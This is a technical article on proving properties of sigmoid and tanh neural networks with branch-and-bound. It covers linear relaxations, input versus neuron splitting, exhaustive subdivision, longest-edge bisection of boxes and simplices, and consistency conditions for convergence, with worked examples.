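# Exhaustive subdivision and bound consistency: when branch-and-bound converges on sigmoid and tanh networks

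## Network verification as a search over a continuous domain

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. The requirement may be that an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel changes slightly, or that a controller never issues a command outside a safe range. The set of inputs is continuous, so no program can check every input one at a time. Most verifiers that aim at a definite answer use branch-and-bound, a search that cuts the set into parts, computes a guaranteed lower bound on each part, and discards the parts where the bound proves that the requirement holds. This search can always end after finitely many cuts for networks of ReLU neurons, which compute max(z, 0), but for networks of sigmoid or tanh neurons, whose response is a smooth curve, it may go on forever, depending on conditions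 from the theory of global optimisation.

### The statement to prove

Network and requirement fit into a single function. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, append the requirement to the network as extra layers. If a weighted sum of the outputs has to exceed a threshold b, one more linear layer computes that sum minus b. Requirements joined by "and" or "or" need units that output the largest of their inputs, but the result is again one number. What remains to prove is

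f(x) > 0 for every x in X,

where X is a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input. For a classifier, f(x) can be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, with X containing all images whose pixels each differ from a given image by at most some ε.

The claim now depends on the sign of the minimum of f over X. If the minimum is negative, the point where f attains it is a counterexample. If it is positive, its value is the margin by which the property holds. A verifier can prove the property with any lower bound above zero, without finding the minimum itself, so cruder bounds are enough when the margin is wide.

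### Sigmoid and tanh networks

A feedforward network alternates two operations. Layer k first forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs,

zₖ = Wₖ aₖ₋₁ + bₖ,

with a matrix of weights Wₖ and a vector of offsets bₖ, and then applies a fixed function σ to each entry: aₖ = σ(zₖ). The first layer takes a₀ = x, and the last layer stops after the weighted sum. The entry of zₖ that belongs to one neuron is that neuron's pre-activation, the number that enters σ. As x ranges over X, each pre-activation ranges over some set of values, and a verifier encloses that set in an interval [l, u], the neuron's pre-activation interval.

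The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), runs from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (1 − e⁻²ᶻ)/(1 + e⁻²ᶻ), runs from −1 to 1. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, the two curves differ only by scaling and a shift, so an argument about one carries over to the other. Both are convex (bend upwards) for negative z and concave (bend downwards) for positive z. For the sigmoid, this follows from the second derivative, which *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) gives as σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ). It is zero only at z = 0, where σ = 1/2, and changes sign there.

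### Straight lines around a curve

Everything in f except σ is linear, and a linear function is easy to minimise over a box because its minimum is at a corner. The usual way to get a lower bound is therefore to enclose each curve between two straight lines that are valid on its pre-activation interval. This gives a relaxation, an easier problem whose minimum is never above the true minimum on the part.

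*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives upper and lower bounding lines for tanh and the sigmoid. If the interval lies to the right of zero, the curve is concave, so the chord joining its endpoints runs below it and a tangent at any point of the interval runs above it. To the left of zero, the tangent runs below the curve and the chord above. If the interval straddles zero, the chord may cross the curve. The upper line then passes through the curve's left endpoint and is tangent to the curve at a point d to the right of zero, which a binary search finds. The lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent to the curve to the left of zero. If either tangent point falls outside the interval, the chord replaces that line.

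On [−1, 1], for instance, the upper line starts at (−1, −0.762) with slope 0.816 and touches tanh near z = 0.46. The lower line is its reflection through the origin, so the two are parallel and enclose the curve in a strip of height 0.11. Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018), in *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, use the convex and concave envelopes of tanh, which are tighter because they follow the curve where its curvature allows and a straight line elsewhere.

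To bound a whole network from below, Zhang and colleagues work backwards from the output. They replace each neuron's output with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. Repeating this layer by layer gives one linear function of x that lies below f on the whole part. The lines in each layer depend on that layer's pre-activation intervals, so the verifier must first compute those intervals, from the first layer to the last.

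### One search from start to finish

Take a network with one input and two hidden tanh neurons,

f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.05, on X = [0, 2].

The minimum of f is 0.05, at x = 0, so the property holds with margin 0.05. The pre-activations are 2x, with interval [0, 4], and x, with interval [0, 2]. The first neuron enters with a plus sign, so it needs a linear lower bound, and we use the chord 0.500x. The second enters with a minus sign, so it needs a linear upper bound, and we use the tangent at the midpoint x = 1, which is 0.342 + 0.420x. Combining the two gives f(x) ≥ 0.080x − 0.292. This bound is −0.292 at x = 0, so it does not prove the property.

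The search now selects an undecided part (so far there is only [0, 2]), splits it, bounds f on both pieces with new chords and tangents, and discards any piece with a bound above zero. It then repeats these steps.

| Part | Lower bound on f | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | −0.292 | undecided, split at 1 |
| [1, 2] | 0.054 | discard |
| [0, 1] | −0.019 | undecided, split at 0.5 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.230 | discard |
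| [0, 0.5] | 0.040 | discard |

No parts remain to check, so two splits and five bound computations have proved the property for every x in [0, 2]. The second split was in the left half, where f is small, and the right half needed only one bound computation. A verifier also evaluates f at points inside the parts during the search, because a single point where f is at or below zero is a counterexample and ends the search.

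Bunel and colleagues give a version for optimisation in which the search also keeps the lowest value of f found so far, discards every part whose lower bound exceeds that value, and stops when the value and the lowest remaining bound differ by less than a tolerance. Verification is the special case in which the threshold for discarding parts is zero from the start.

### Finite trees and endless ones

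The search forms a tree with X at the root and, below each part, the pieces it was split into. With ReLU neurons, this tree can be finite because a ReLU has only one kink, at zero. Once the search splits the ReLU's input z at zero, the neuron outputs 0 on one side and z on the other, so neither side needs a relaxation.

Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −2 and 2 and output y = −max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − x₂, 0). The claim to verify is that y stays above −5. Splitting the first neuron at zero gives two cases. Where x₁ + x₂ is positive, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = −(x₁ + x₂), which has a minimum of −4. By symmetry, the minimum is also −4 in the other case, so the claim holds. The split replaces a problem with two kinks by two linear programs (minimisations of a linear function under linear constraints), which a solver can solve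 exactly.

A network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive neurons (*Learning to Split*, 2025), and no path through the tree needs more than N cuts. Checking every combination would be impractical for large N, but most searches stop far short of that. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives a four-neuron example in which the finished tree has nine nodes, including five leaves, compared with sixteen leaves for full enumeration. Even when a search does not stop early, the 2ᴺ limit guarantees that it will end with an answer, so no theory of convergence is needed.

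Splitting a tanh neuron's input interval never makes the neuron linear, because the second derivative of tanh is zero only at z = 0. Even after a thousand cuts of [0, 1], every piece still has a gap between chord and tangent. The search may therefore split the same neuron repeatedly, and nothing limits the depth of the tree.

A verifier also can't simply pass the small pieces to an exact solver. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that exact verification of networks with smooth activations such as tanh leads to transcendental constraints, and that whether any algorithm can decide those in general depends on contested hypotheses. They study a version with a tolerance δ, in which the verifier only has to distinguish networks with some output within δ of the forbidden region from networks with every output more than 2δ away. This version is NP-complete for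 tanh and sigmoid, even when no layer has more than six neurons, so it is decidable, though probably not quickly in the worst case.

The search in the worked example ended because the bounds on the small parts, though still inexact, were off by less than the 0.05 margin where the function was closest to zero. Without the constant 0.05, the function is f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), which is never negative on [0, 2], so the weaker claim f(x) ≥ 0 is true. But on every part [0, w], the tangent at the midpoint meets the vertical axis slightly above zero, so the lower bound at x = 0 is slightly below zero. Halving w shrinks this shortfall but never removes it, so a search with these bounds never finishes.

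When the margin is positive, brute force can settle the question. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) encloses the activations between step-shaped bounds of step width Δ and shows that the answer is conclusive once Δ is smaller than |m|/(2C), where m is the true minimum and C is a constant of the network. That guarantee assumes that the steps are fine everywhere. Branch-and-bound is attractive because it refines only some regions, but it might make all its cuts where they do not help. Ruling this out requires showing that the parts shrink in the right way (exhaustive subdivision) and that the bounds converge to f as they do (consistent bounding).

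### Cutting inputs or cutting neurons

The example so far has split only the input, but a verifier can also split the intervals of hidden neurons. Lu and Kumar (2019) compare the two options in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*. Input splitting divides the range of one input, usually in half, and leaves the other inputs' ranges unchanged. Hidden splitting picks a neuron inside the network and divides its pre-activation interval [l, u] at some point p into [l, p] and [p, u]. The only sensible p for a ReLU is zero, but for tanh any point between l and u is a candidate, so a verifier for general activations, such as GenBaB, needs a rule for choosing the point as well as the neuron.

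Input splitting is the simpler of the two methods. It always divides a box into smaller, non-empty boxes, and as Bunel and colleagues note, narrower input ranges let the verifier recompute tighter intervals in every layer. It is hard to outperform on problems with few inputs. Schweidtmann and Mitsos trained a tanh network with two inputs and 47 hidden neurons, then searched for its minimum using two formulations. Treating every quantity in the network as a variable gave a problem with 101 variables and 99 equality constraints. Searching over the inputs alone left 2 variables and no equality constraints, and took over 190 times less computing time. Part of that gain comes from the smaller linear programs, so the factor does not measure the effect of splitting alone.

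Splitting input ranges is less effective for images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so halving each range once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. No search would create them all, but each individual cut also achieves little. If a first-layer neuron sums 3,000 inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, halving the range of one input shortens the neuron's pre-activation interval by one part in 6,000. Hidden splitting halves that interval with a single cut. This is appealing because the curvature of the neurons is the only source of error in the relaxation, so the cut acts directly where the error arises.

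Lu and Kumar, relying on experimental comparisons by Bunel and colleagues, describe ReLU splitting as more effective than input splitting for large ReLU networks, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) does not use input splitting for this reason. These results do not transfer directly to tanh networks, because part of the advantage is that a single split makes a ReLU linear on each branch, while a tanh stays nonlinear.

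Hidden splitting can also loosen the bound, as the worked example shows. Splitting the second neuron's interval [0, 2] at 1 gives a lower piece in which that neuron's pre-activation is at most 1. Since the pre-activation is x itself, this split constraint forces x ≤ 1, and a verifier that applies this limit to the input gets −0.019, the same bound as from cutting the input. A verifier that only replaces the one interval, and still lets x range up to 2 and the other neuron up to 4, computes −0.592, which is worse than the −0.292 it had before the cut. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a plain bounding pass treats each neuron separately and cannot use a constraint that links them through the input. In a real network the link is also harder to use, because a part is the set of all inputs in X that satisfy a list of split constraints, and for neurons beyond the first layer its boundary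 is curved. The part may even be empty without the verifier detecting it.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that case splitting, though typical of piecewise-linear neurons, has also worked for general activations. Ugare and colleagues say that input splitting has a guarantee, up to a chosen tolerance, for every activation function. They also claim, without proof, that splitting the activations of tanh and sigmoid networks cannot give complete verification. This is correct if it means that no finite number of splits makes the relaxation exact, because, as explained above, the curve is never straight. But a search with a positive margin needs only bounds that are close enough to exact, and the lack of a finite tree with exact bounds does not by itself rule those out.

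## Exhaustive subdivision and longest-edge bisection

A branch-and-bound search that never finishes builds an infinite tree. Each part is split into at most two pieces, so the tree contains an infinite path. Such a path is a nested sequence M₁ ⊃ M₂ ⊃ M₃ ⊃ …, in which each part comes from splitting the one before. To prove that the search ends, it is enough to show that every such sequence eventually reaches a part that the search can decide. The classical argument first shows that the parts in each sequence shrink.

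The diameter δ(M) of a part M is the largest distance between two of its points. A splitting rule is exhaustive if

δ(Mₖ) → 0 as k → ∞

along every nested sequence that the rule can produce. For closed and bounded parts, this is the same as requiring that only one point belongs to all the parts in the sequence. To see why, choose two points in each Mₖ that are δ(Mₖ) apart. Some subsequence of these pairs converges, both limits lie in every part, and the distance between them is the limit of the diameters. If that limit is positive, the parts have two different points in common. If it is zero, they have exactly one.

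In 1975, Reiner Horst stated that repeatedly bisecting a longest edge of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their counterpart in higher dimensions) gives nested sequences of simplices that each converge to a single point, as Korotov (2026) recounts in *On degeneration of tetrahedra under longest-edge n-section refinement*. Nguyen Van Thoai and Hoang Tuy introduced the term "exhaustive" for this property in 1980, in work on a method that splits cones. Horst and Tuy's textbook *Global Optimization: Deterministic Approaches* made it a standard condition in convergence proofs.

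Exhaustiveness in the classical sense is a condition on infinite nested sequences of parts, and it does not concern which parts the search splits. Korotov notes that if a search keeps splitting one tetrahedron and its descendants and never returns to the others, the largest diameter in the whole partition need not go to zero. *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (2026) uses the word "exhaustive" for two separate assumptions. "Exhaustive outer branching" is the classical condition, while "exhaustive node refinement" requires the search to return eventually to every region that can still determine the global lower bound.

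### Smaller at every step, but not small

Every split replaces a part with strictly smaller pieces, but the diameters over successive splits can still decrease to a positive limit. This can happen because of which sides are split or where they are cut.

If we start with the unit square and always halve its horizontal side, then after k cuts the part is 2⁻ᵏ wide and still 1 high. Its area has halved k times, but its diameter √(1 + 4⁻ᵏ) has only fallen from 1.414 to 1.118 to 1.031 and stays above 1 however many cuts we make. The nested parts shrink to a vertical segment of length 1. If the error of the lower bound depends on the height of the part, these cuts can't reduce the error below a certain limit. The diameter does shrink to 0 if every side is halved infinitely often along every nested sequence, for example by taking the sides in turn. Rules that cut the side with the highest score may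 not do this, and the same risk exists when the rule scores hidden neurons instead of sides.

Suppose we cut a piece of length 1/4 from one end of the unit interval, then a piece of length 1/8 from what remains, then 1/16, and so on. The remaining piece has length 3/4, then 5/8, then 9/16. The lengths cut off add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so the remaining piece never gets shorter than 1/2. Cutting every side infinitely often is therefore not enough to shrink the piece to a point, since the interval has only one side and every step cuts it. This happens because each cut removes a smaller fraction of the current piece: 1/4, then 1/6, then 1/10, then 1/18.

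The remedy is to keep cut points away from the ends by requiring every cut to leave at least a fraction α of the edge on either side, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2. Each cut then multiplies the length by at most 1 − α, so after k cuts the length is at most (1 − α)ᵏ times the original. This requirement is stronger than necessary. If the cuts remove fractions t₁, t₂, t₃, … of the current piece, each below 1, the remaining length is the product of the factors 1 − tₖ, which goes to zero exactly when the fractions add up to infinity. For example, removing 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on leaves 1/(k + 1) of the original length after k cuts. But a fixed α is easier to enforce and gives a rate of convergence. A rule that cuts where the relaxation attains its minimum needs this requirement added, because that point can move ever closer to an end.

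A subdivision rule for boxes that meets both requirements is exhaustive, because it cuts every side infinitely often and each cut shortens the side by at least the fraction α. Every side length therefore goes to zero.

### Halving the longest side of a box

Longest-edge bisection meets both requirements automatically. For a box with side lengths s₁, …, sₙ, the squared diameter is δ² = s₁² + … + sₙ². Let s be the longest side. Since the largest of n numbers is at least their average, s² ≥ δ²/n. Halving this side replaces s² with s²/4 and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the new diameter satisfies

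δ_new² = δ² − (3/4)s² ≤ (1 − 3/(4n)) δ².

The factor depends only on the number of sides, n, so after k splits the squared diameter is at most (1 − 3/(4n))ᵏ times the original, whichever half the sequence follows at each split. This bound goes to zero as k grows.

For n = 2, the factor is 5/8. Starting from the unit square, the first four cuts give the following values.

| Cuts | Sides | Squared diameter | Guaranteed by the factor 5/8 |
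|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 × 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.781 |
| 3 | 1/4 × 1/2 | 0.313 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 1/4 × 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.305 |

The first cut achieves exactly the guaranteed reduction because equal sides are the worst case. The second cut does better because the remaining long side contributes 1 of the squared diameter of 1.25. The guarantee puts the diameter below 0.01 after 22 cuts, but the actual sequence needs only 15.

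In high dimensions, the contraction is slow. For the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, the factor is 0.99976, and the bound guarantees half the original diameter only after about 5,700 successive splits. If all the sides start equal, halving the diameter actually takes 3,072 splits, one for each input. Both counts are along a single path through the tree. Exhaustiveness only describes the limit, so a search with a time budget may stop long before the diameters are small.

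The same calculation works for off-centre cuts. If every cut leaves at least a fraction α of the longest side in each piece, the larger piece satisfies δ_new² ≤ (1 − α(2 − α)/n) δ². Setting α = 1/2 gives the formula for halving. As α approaches 0, the factor approaches 1, so in the limit the bound no longer guarantees that the pieces shrink.

### Kearfott's bound for simplices

An m-dimensional simplex is the region spanned by m + 1 corners that do not all lie in a space of lower dimension. Horst replaced boxes with simplices in a method for minimising concave functions, and much of the theory of exhaustive subdivision concerns them. To bisect a simplex, find its longest edge, take the midpoint M, and form two new simplices by replacing one endpoint of that edge or the other with M. Kearfott (1978), in *A proof of convergence and an error bound*, showed that after p bisections every resulting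 simplex has a diameter of at most

(√3/2)^⌊p/m⌋

times the original, where ⌊p/m⌋ is p/m rounded down. For a tetrahedron (m = 3), every three bisections multiply this bound by 0.866, so 15 of them guarantee a diameter no more than half the original.

The number √3/2 comes from the length of a median. Let AB be a longest edge, with length h, and let C be any other corner. Then

|MC|² = ½|AC|² + ½|BC|² − ¼|AB|² ≤ ¾h²,

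because neither AC nor BC is longer than h. Each new edge from M to another corner is thus at most 0.866h long, and the two halves of AB have length h/2. In an equilateral triangle, the median has exactly the length 0.866h.

Korotov uses this fact to give a short proof of a weaker bound. A tetrahedron has six edges, and bisection never creates an edge longer than 0.866h, so any longer edge in a descendant must be an edge of the original tetrahedron. While any of these remain, the longest-edge rule cuts one at each step. After six bisections none remain, however ties are broken. An m-dimensional simplex has m(m + 1)/2 edges, so this argument guarantees a factor of 0.866 for every m(m + 1)/2 bisections, whereas Kearfott's bound guarantees it for every m.

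Horst returned to the subject in 1997 with a generalised bisection that allows the cut point to vary along a longest edge. If the point P divides AB in the ratio t to 1 − t, the median formula becomes

|PC|² = (1 − t)|AC|² + t|BC|² − t(1 − t)|AB|² ≤ (1 − t(1 − t))h².

If t always stays between α and 1 − α, the factor is at most 1 − α(1 − α), which is below 1, and the argument about leftover edges still works. For α = 1/10, new edges are at most 0.954h long, compared with 0.866h for midpoints. The longer piece of AB is at most 0.9h long, so it is also within the 0.954h limit. Without a positive α, the factor can approach 1, and a nested sequence may then stop shrinking, like the interval that lost only half its length.

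### Which side to cut

Cutting the longest side ignores how the function f behaves. It seems wasteful to cut two inputs equally often if f changes quickly along one and hardly at all along the other. Csendes and Ratz (1997), in *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization*, worked out how far a rule can depart from cutting the longest side and still converge.

They study interval branch-and-bound, which encloses all values of f on a box Y in an interval F(Y). They assume that F(Y) contains F(Z) whenever Y contains Z, and that the width of F(Y) goes to zero as Y shrinks to a point. At each step, their algorithm takes the box with the lowest lower bound and splits it at the midpoint of one side. It discards a piece if its lower bound exceeds the best known value, or if the enclosure of some partial derivative excludes zero, because f then has no stationary point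 there. The derivative test can discard a minimiser on the boundary of the domain, so they assume that f attains its global minimum at a stationary point.

Csendes and Ratz call a rule balanced if, along every infinite nested sequence of boxes that the algorithm splits, it selects every side of positive length infinitely often. They prove that the widths of the boxes go to zero if and only if the rule is balanced. Each midpoint cut halves the selected side, so a side of positive length fails to shrink to zero exactly when the rule cuts it only finitely often. With a balanced rule, F(Y) also converges to the global minimum of f, and the boxes accumulate only at global minimisers.

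The converse for function values has an exception, because an unbalanced rule can still find the minimum if f equals its minimum everywhere on a box that extends along all the neglected sides. Cutting those sides would not help the search.

The paper compares four rules. Each rule scores every side and cuts the one with the highest score, breaking ties by lowest index. The derivatives in the table are partial derivatives along the side being scored.

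| Rule | Score of a side | Is it balanced? | Total time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | length | yes | 19,027 s |
| B | length × width of the derivative's enclosure | yes, except where the limit contains only minimisers | 1,958 s |
| C | length × largest absolute value in the derivative's enclosure | same as B | 1,684 s |
| D | length ÷ smallest absolute value of the variable (length alone if the side contains zero) | yes | 213,183 s |

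The rules can choose different sides of the same box. Ratz and Csendes (1995), in *On the Selection of Subdivision Directions in Interval Branch-and-Bound Methods*, give the example f(x) = x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ in [0, 1], x₂ in [−10, 20] and x₃ in [1000, 2000]. Rule A cuts the third side, whose length is 1,000. Rule B gives the first two sides the same score and so cuts the first. Rules C and D both cut the second side at x₂ = 5, and on the upper half f lies between 0 and 40,000. If the search has already found a point where f is at most −10,000, it can discard this upper half, whereas a cut by rule A or B leaves both halves to search.

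Rule A is balanced because if it stopped cutting one side, the others would keep halving until that side was the longest, and the rule would then have to cut it. For rules B and C, the argument also uses derivatives. Suppose the rule cuts side i only finitely often and side j infinitely often. The score of side j goes to zero, and the score of side i must too, since it is no higher than side j's whenever the rule cuts j. The length of side i stays fixed after its last cut, so the derivative factor in its score must go to zero. The enclosure of that derivative always contains zero, since otherwise the algorithm would have discarded the box. The derivative itself is therefore zero in the limit, so f is constant along side i and the search loses nothing by leaving it uncut.

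The function f(x) = x₁²x₂⁴ on the unit square shows that this case occurs. Rule C gives the two sides scores of 2 and 4 and cuts the second side. On the lower half, the scores are 0.125 and 0.25, so it cuts the second side again, and it keeps doing so forever. The boxes converge to the segment where x₂ = 0, and f equals its minimum, zero, everywhere on it. The rule is not exhaustive here, but the algorithm still finds the minimum.

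Without the derivative test, this protection disappears. For f(x) = x₁ + x₂², the derivative along x₁ is exactly 1, so the derivative's enclosure has width zero and rule B gives the first side a score of zero. The rule therefore never cuts that side, however much f varies along it, and F(Y) never becomes narrow. For verification, which needs only a lower bound, this example is harmless if F(Y) is the exact range of f, because the lower end of the interval is then correct from the start. But if the lower bound has an error along a side that the rule never cuts, that error could remain forever.

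All four rules solved all 39 test problems, but most of the advantage of B and C in the table's totals comes from one parameter-estimation problem with five variables. It took rule A 18,343 seconds, compared with 1,379 for rule B and 1,080 for rule C. Without it, the totals are 683 seconds for A, 579 for B and 604 for C, so B took about 15% less time than A, and C about 12% less. Most of rule D's time went on Goldstein-Price, a two-variable test function that took it 182,204 seconds, compared with 559 for rule A. Balance determines whether the boxes shrink to points, but it does not reliably indicate how much work that takes, since rule D is balanced on every problem and was by far the slowest overall, while the two rules with a theoretical exception were the fastest.

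### Tetrahedra that become flat as they shrink

Engineers who use longest-edge bisection to build meshes for numerical simulation need tetrahedra that are small and do not become arbitrarily flat or thin, because their standard error estimates require both. A convenient measure of shape is volume divided by the cube of the diameter, which does not depend on the tetrahedron's size. It is 0.118 for a regular tetrahedron and goes to zero as the shape degenerates. Rosenberg and Stenger proved in 1975 that triangles do not degenerate, since repeated bisection never produces an angle smaller than half the smallest initial one. Rivara and Levin conjectured in 1992, from numerical tests, that tetrahedra do not degenerate either.

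Korotov (2026) disproved this in *The longest-edge bisection algorithm may produce degenerating tetrahedra*, with an example simple enough to check by hand. For a number a between 0 and 1, let E(a) be the tetrahedron with corners

A = (0, 0, a), B = (0, 0, 0), C = (√a, 0, 0), D = (√a/2, √(7a)/2, 0).

The rule bisects the longest edge, AD, at M, and we keep the piece with corners M, B, C and D. In this piece, BD and CD are equal and longer than every other edge, so the rule may choose either one. If it bisects BD at N, we can keep the piece with corners M, N, B and C. This piece has the same six edge lengths as E(a/2), so it is a copy of E(a/2), and the two steps can be repeated forever.

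| Bisections | a | Diameter | Volume ÷ diameter³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.732 | 0.0424 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.750 | 0.0327 |
| 8 | 1/16 | 0.359 | 0.0186 |
| 20 | 1/1024 | 0.044 | 0.0024 |

Both columns on the right go to zero because the tetrahedron shrinks in every direction, but not at the same rate. Every two bisections halve its height but multiply the edges of its base by 0.707. Its diameter therefore goes to zero, which is all that exhaustiveness requires, while the tetrahedron gets flatter relative to its size. Each bisection halves the volume, so to preserve the shape, every two bisections would have to multiply all lengths by 0.63.

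The example is consistent with Kearfott's bound, since its diameters shrink faster than the bound requires. But it rules out a stronger estimate that Martin Stynes hoped for in 1983, that d bisections in d dimensions would asymptotically halve the diameter, up to a constant factor. That rate holds for triangles, and for tetrahedra it would have implied that shapes never degenerate.

Korotov's example depends on choosing BD over CD each time they tie, so it left open whether a better tie-breaking rule would prevent the problem. Adiprasito, Kalmanovich and Solomon (2026), in *Degenerating Orbits of the Longest Edge Bisection Process*, independently found the same two-step cycle and then a cycle of 32 bisections with a single longest edge at every step, which no tie-breaking rule can prevent. In four dimensions they found a nine-step cycle in which the longest edge is clearly longer than the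 others at every step, so the cycle persists under small changes to the starting simplex, and degeneration occurs for an open set of shapes. They also showed that if the corners of a d-dimensional simplex are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the probability that it has at least one degenerating sequence of descendants is at least 1 − e^(−cd) for some constant c > 0, so it approaches 1 as d grows. Korotov extended the three-dimensional result to rules that divide the longest edge into n equal pieces, for every n ≥ 2, with no ties when n ≥ 3.

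These results all show that a bad nested sequence exists. They do not show that every descendant degenerates, or how much of the original volume badly shaped tetrahedra eventually occupy. They also do not weaken exhaustiveness. Korotov's paper on n equal pieces also proves that the diameters go to zero for every n and every choice among tied edges. Adiprasito and colleagues use Kearfott's theorem to carry a degenerating sequence from a face over to a larger simplex. They can do this only once the edges of the face are the longest ones, and the theorem guarantees that this happens after finitely many bisections.

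In the proof of a later statement in his 1976 paper, Horst wrongly asserted that the longest edge divided by the smallest height stays bounded along a nested sequence. Korotov shows that for E(a) this ratio is at least √((2 + a)/a), which grows without limit as a goes to zero. The error does not affect Horst's claim that the simplices shrink to a point. Flatness also matters less for the values of a linear approximation than for its slope. A linear function that agrees with f at the corners of a simplex takes a weighted average of the corner values at every other point of the simplex. On a small enough simplex it is therefore close to a continuous f, however flat the simplex is, though it may be very steep.

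A bisection rule that keeps its shapes from degenerating is exhaustive. Each bisection halves the volume, so if the ratio of volume to diameter³ stays above a positive constant, the diameter must go to zero. So any bisection rule whose diameters do not go to zero must produce degenerating shapes. Korotov and Michaud (2026) give an example in *Largest-dihedral-angle bisection algorithm does not preserve mesh regularity for tetrahedral partitions*. Their rule chooses the cut by the largest angle between two faces instead of the longest edge. They construct a tetrahedron with a nested sequence that collapses onto an edge of length 1, although the largest angle is unique at every step and all the angles between faces stay well away from 0° and 180°. Unlike longest-edge bisection, this rule is not exhaustive, because one edge never gets shorter, like the vertical side of the square.

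Longest-edge bisection controls the shape of boxes as well as their size. Halving the longest side, of length L, creates a side of length L/2 and leaves no side longer than L. If the new side is the shortest, the ratio of longest to shortest side is at most 2. If another side is the shortest, the ratio has not increased. The ratio therefore never exceeds the larger of 2 and its initial value, so a verifier that halves the longest side of its input box can't produce the degeneration found in tetrahedra.

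## Consistent bounds and the convergence theorem

Under exhaustive subdivision, every nested sequence of parts shrinks to a point. A search can still fail if its lower bounds do not rise to the value of f at that point, or if it never returns to the parts with the lowest bounds. *Branch-and-Bound Methods*, an early general account, gives convergence conditions for searches that never finish. *Convergence and restart in branch-and-bound algorithms for global optimization* (Tuy and Horst, 1988) develops the theory for continuous problems and applies it to concave functions and to differences of convex functions. Later authors cite the definitions in *Branch and Bound*, a chapter of Horst and Tuy's textbook (1990).

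The theory covers the minimisation of a continuous function f over a closed and bounded set D, whose points are called feasible. This is slightly more general than verification, where D is the whole input box X. In other applications, D contains only the points of a box that satisfy further constraints. Let v be the minimum of f over D. For each part M, the search computes a lower bound β(M), which is at most f(x) for every feasible x in M. After k steps, αₖ is the lowest value of f found so far at a feasible point, and βₖ is the smallest β(M) among the remaining parts. The search deletes a part when its lower bound exceeds αₖ.

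This rule never deletes a part that contains a minimiser, because the bound on such a part is at most v and αₖ is at least v. The minimum therefore always lies between βₖ and αₖ, and the question is whether βₖ and αₖ converge to the same value.

### Consistent and strongly consistent bounds

Horst and Tuy call the bounds consistent if the search can always split a remaining part further and, along every nested sequence M₁ ⊃ M₂ ⊃ …,

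α − β(M_q) → 0 as q → ∞,

where α is the best value known when the search reaches M_q. This condition compares the lower bound with what the search has found, so it depends on the sampled points as well as on the relaxation.

Strong consistency compares the lower bound with f itself. Li and Grossmann restate Horst and Tuy's definition in *On Solving Nonconvex Two-Stage Stochastic Programs with Generalized Benders Decomposition*. Let M̄ be the intersection of a nested sequence of parts M_q. The bounds are strongly consistent if M̄ contains a feasible point and, for at least a subsequence, the lower bound β(M_q) converges to the minimum of f over the feasible points of M̄. Under exhaustive subdivision, M̄ is a single point x̄, and the condition becomes β(M_q) → f(x̄).

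Strongly consistent bounds are also consistent if the subdivision is exhaustive and the search evaluates f at a feasible point y_q in each part M_q. The points y_q converge to x̄, so f(y_q) converges to f(x̄) by continuity. The best known value α is at most f(y_q) and at least β(M_q), because the search would otherwise have deleted M_q. The difference α − β(M_q) therefore lies between 0 and f(y_q) − β(M_q), which goes to zero.

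### Bounds that never worsen but never converge

Some authors use "consistent" for a much weaker property. Davarnia, Kiaghadi and Qiu (2024), in *A graphical framework for global optimization of mixed-integer nonlinear programs*, call a bound consistent if β(M) ≥ β(N) whenever M is contained in N, which means only that the bound never worsens on a smaller part. They call a bound "convergent" if it also satisfies β(M_q) → f(x̄). Their convergence proof uses both properties, so it is sound, but a reader who knows Horst and Tuy's definition could think the first property guarantees more than it does.

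In the worked example f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.05 on [0, 2], the chord and tangent on the whole interval gave f(x) ≥ 0.080x − 0.292. Suppose a verifier saves time by computing this line once and reusing it on every part. The bound never worsens, because the minimum of a fixed line over part of an interval can't be lower than its minimum over the whole. But the bound stays at −0.292 on [0, 1], [0, 1/2], [0, 1/4] and every later part that contains 0, so the search splits these parts forever, although the property holds with margin 0.05. A stall is an endless sequence of parts like this one, in which the bounds stay below zero by a fixed amount despite a positive margin.

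A bound can even be exact on single points and still not converge. Wechsung and Barton (2014), in *Global optimization of bounded factorable functions with discontinuities*, study McCormick relaxations, which relax a formula one operation at a time. They take the step function π(x), which is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0, and write the zero function as π(x) − π(x). On the interval [−1/l, 1/l], each copy of π ranges from 0 to 1. The method treats the copies separately, so its lower bound is −1 however small the interval is. On the single point 0, the bound is 0, which is correct. Wechsung and Barton prove that these relaxations never worsen on a smaller part, so this bound too is consistent in the weaker sense. This failure occurs only with a jump like the one in π, because interval bounds on a formula built from continuous operations converge as the box shrinks to a point.

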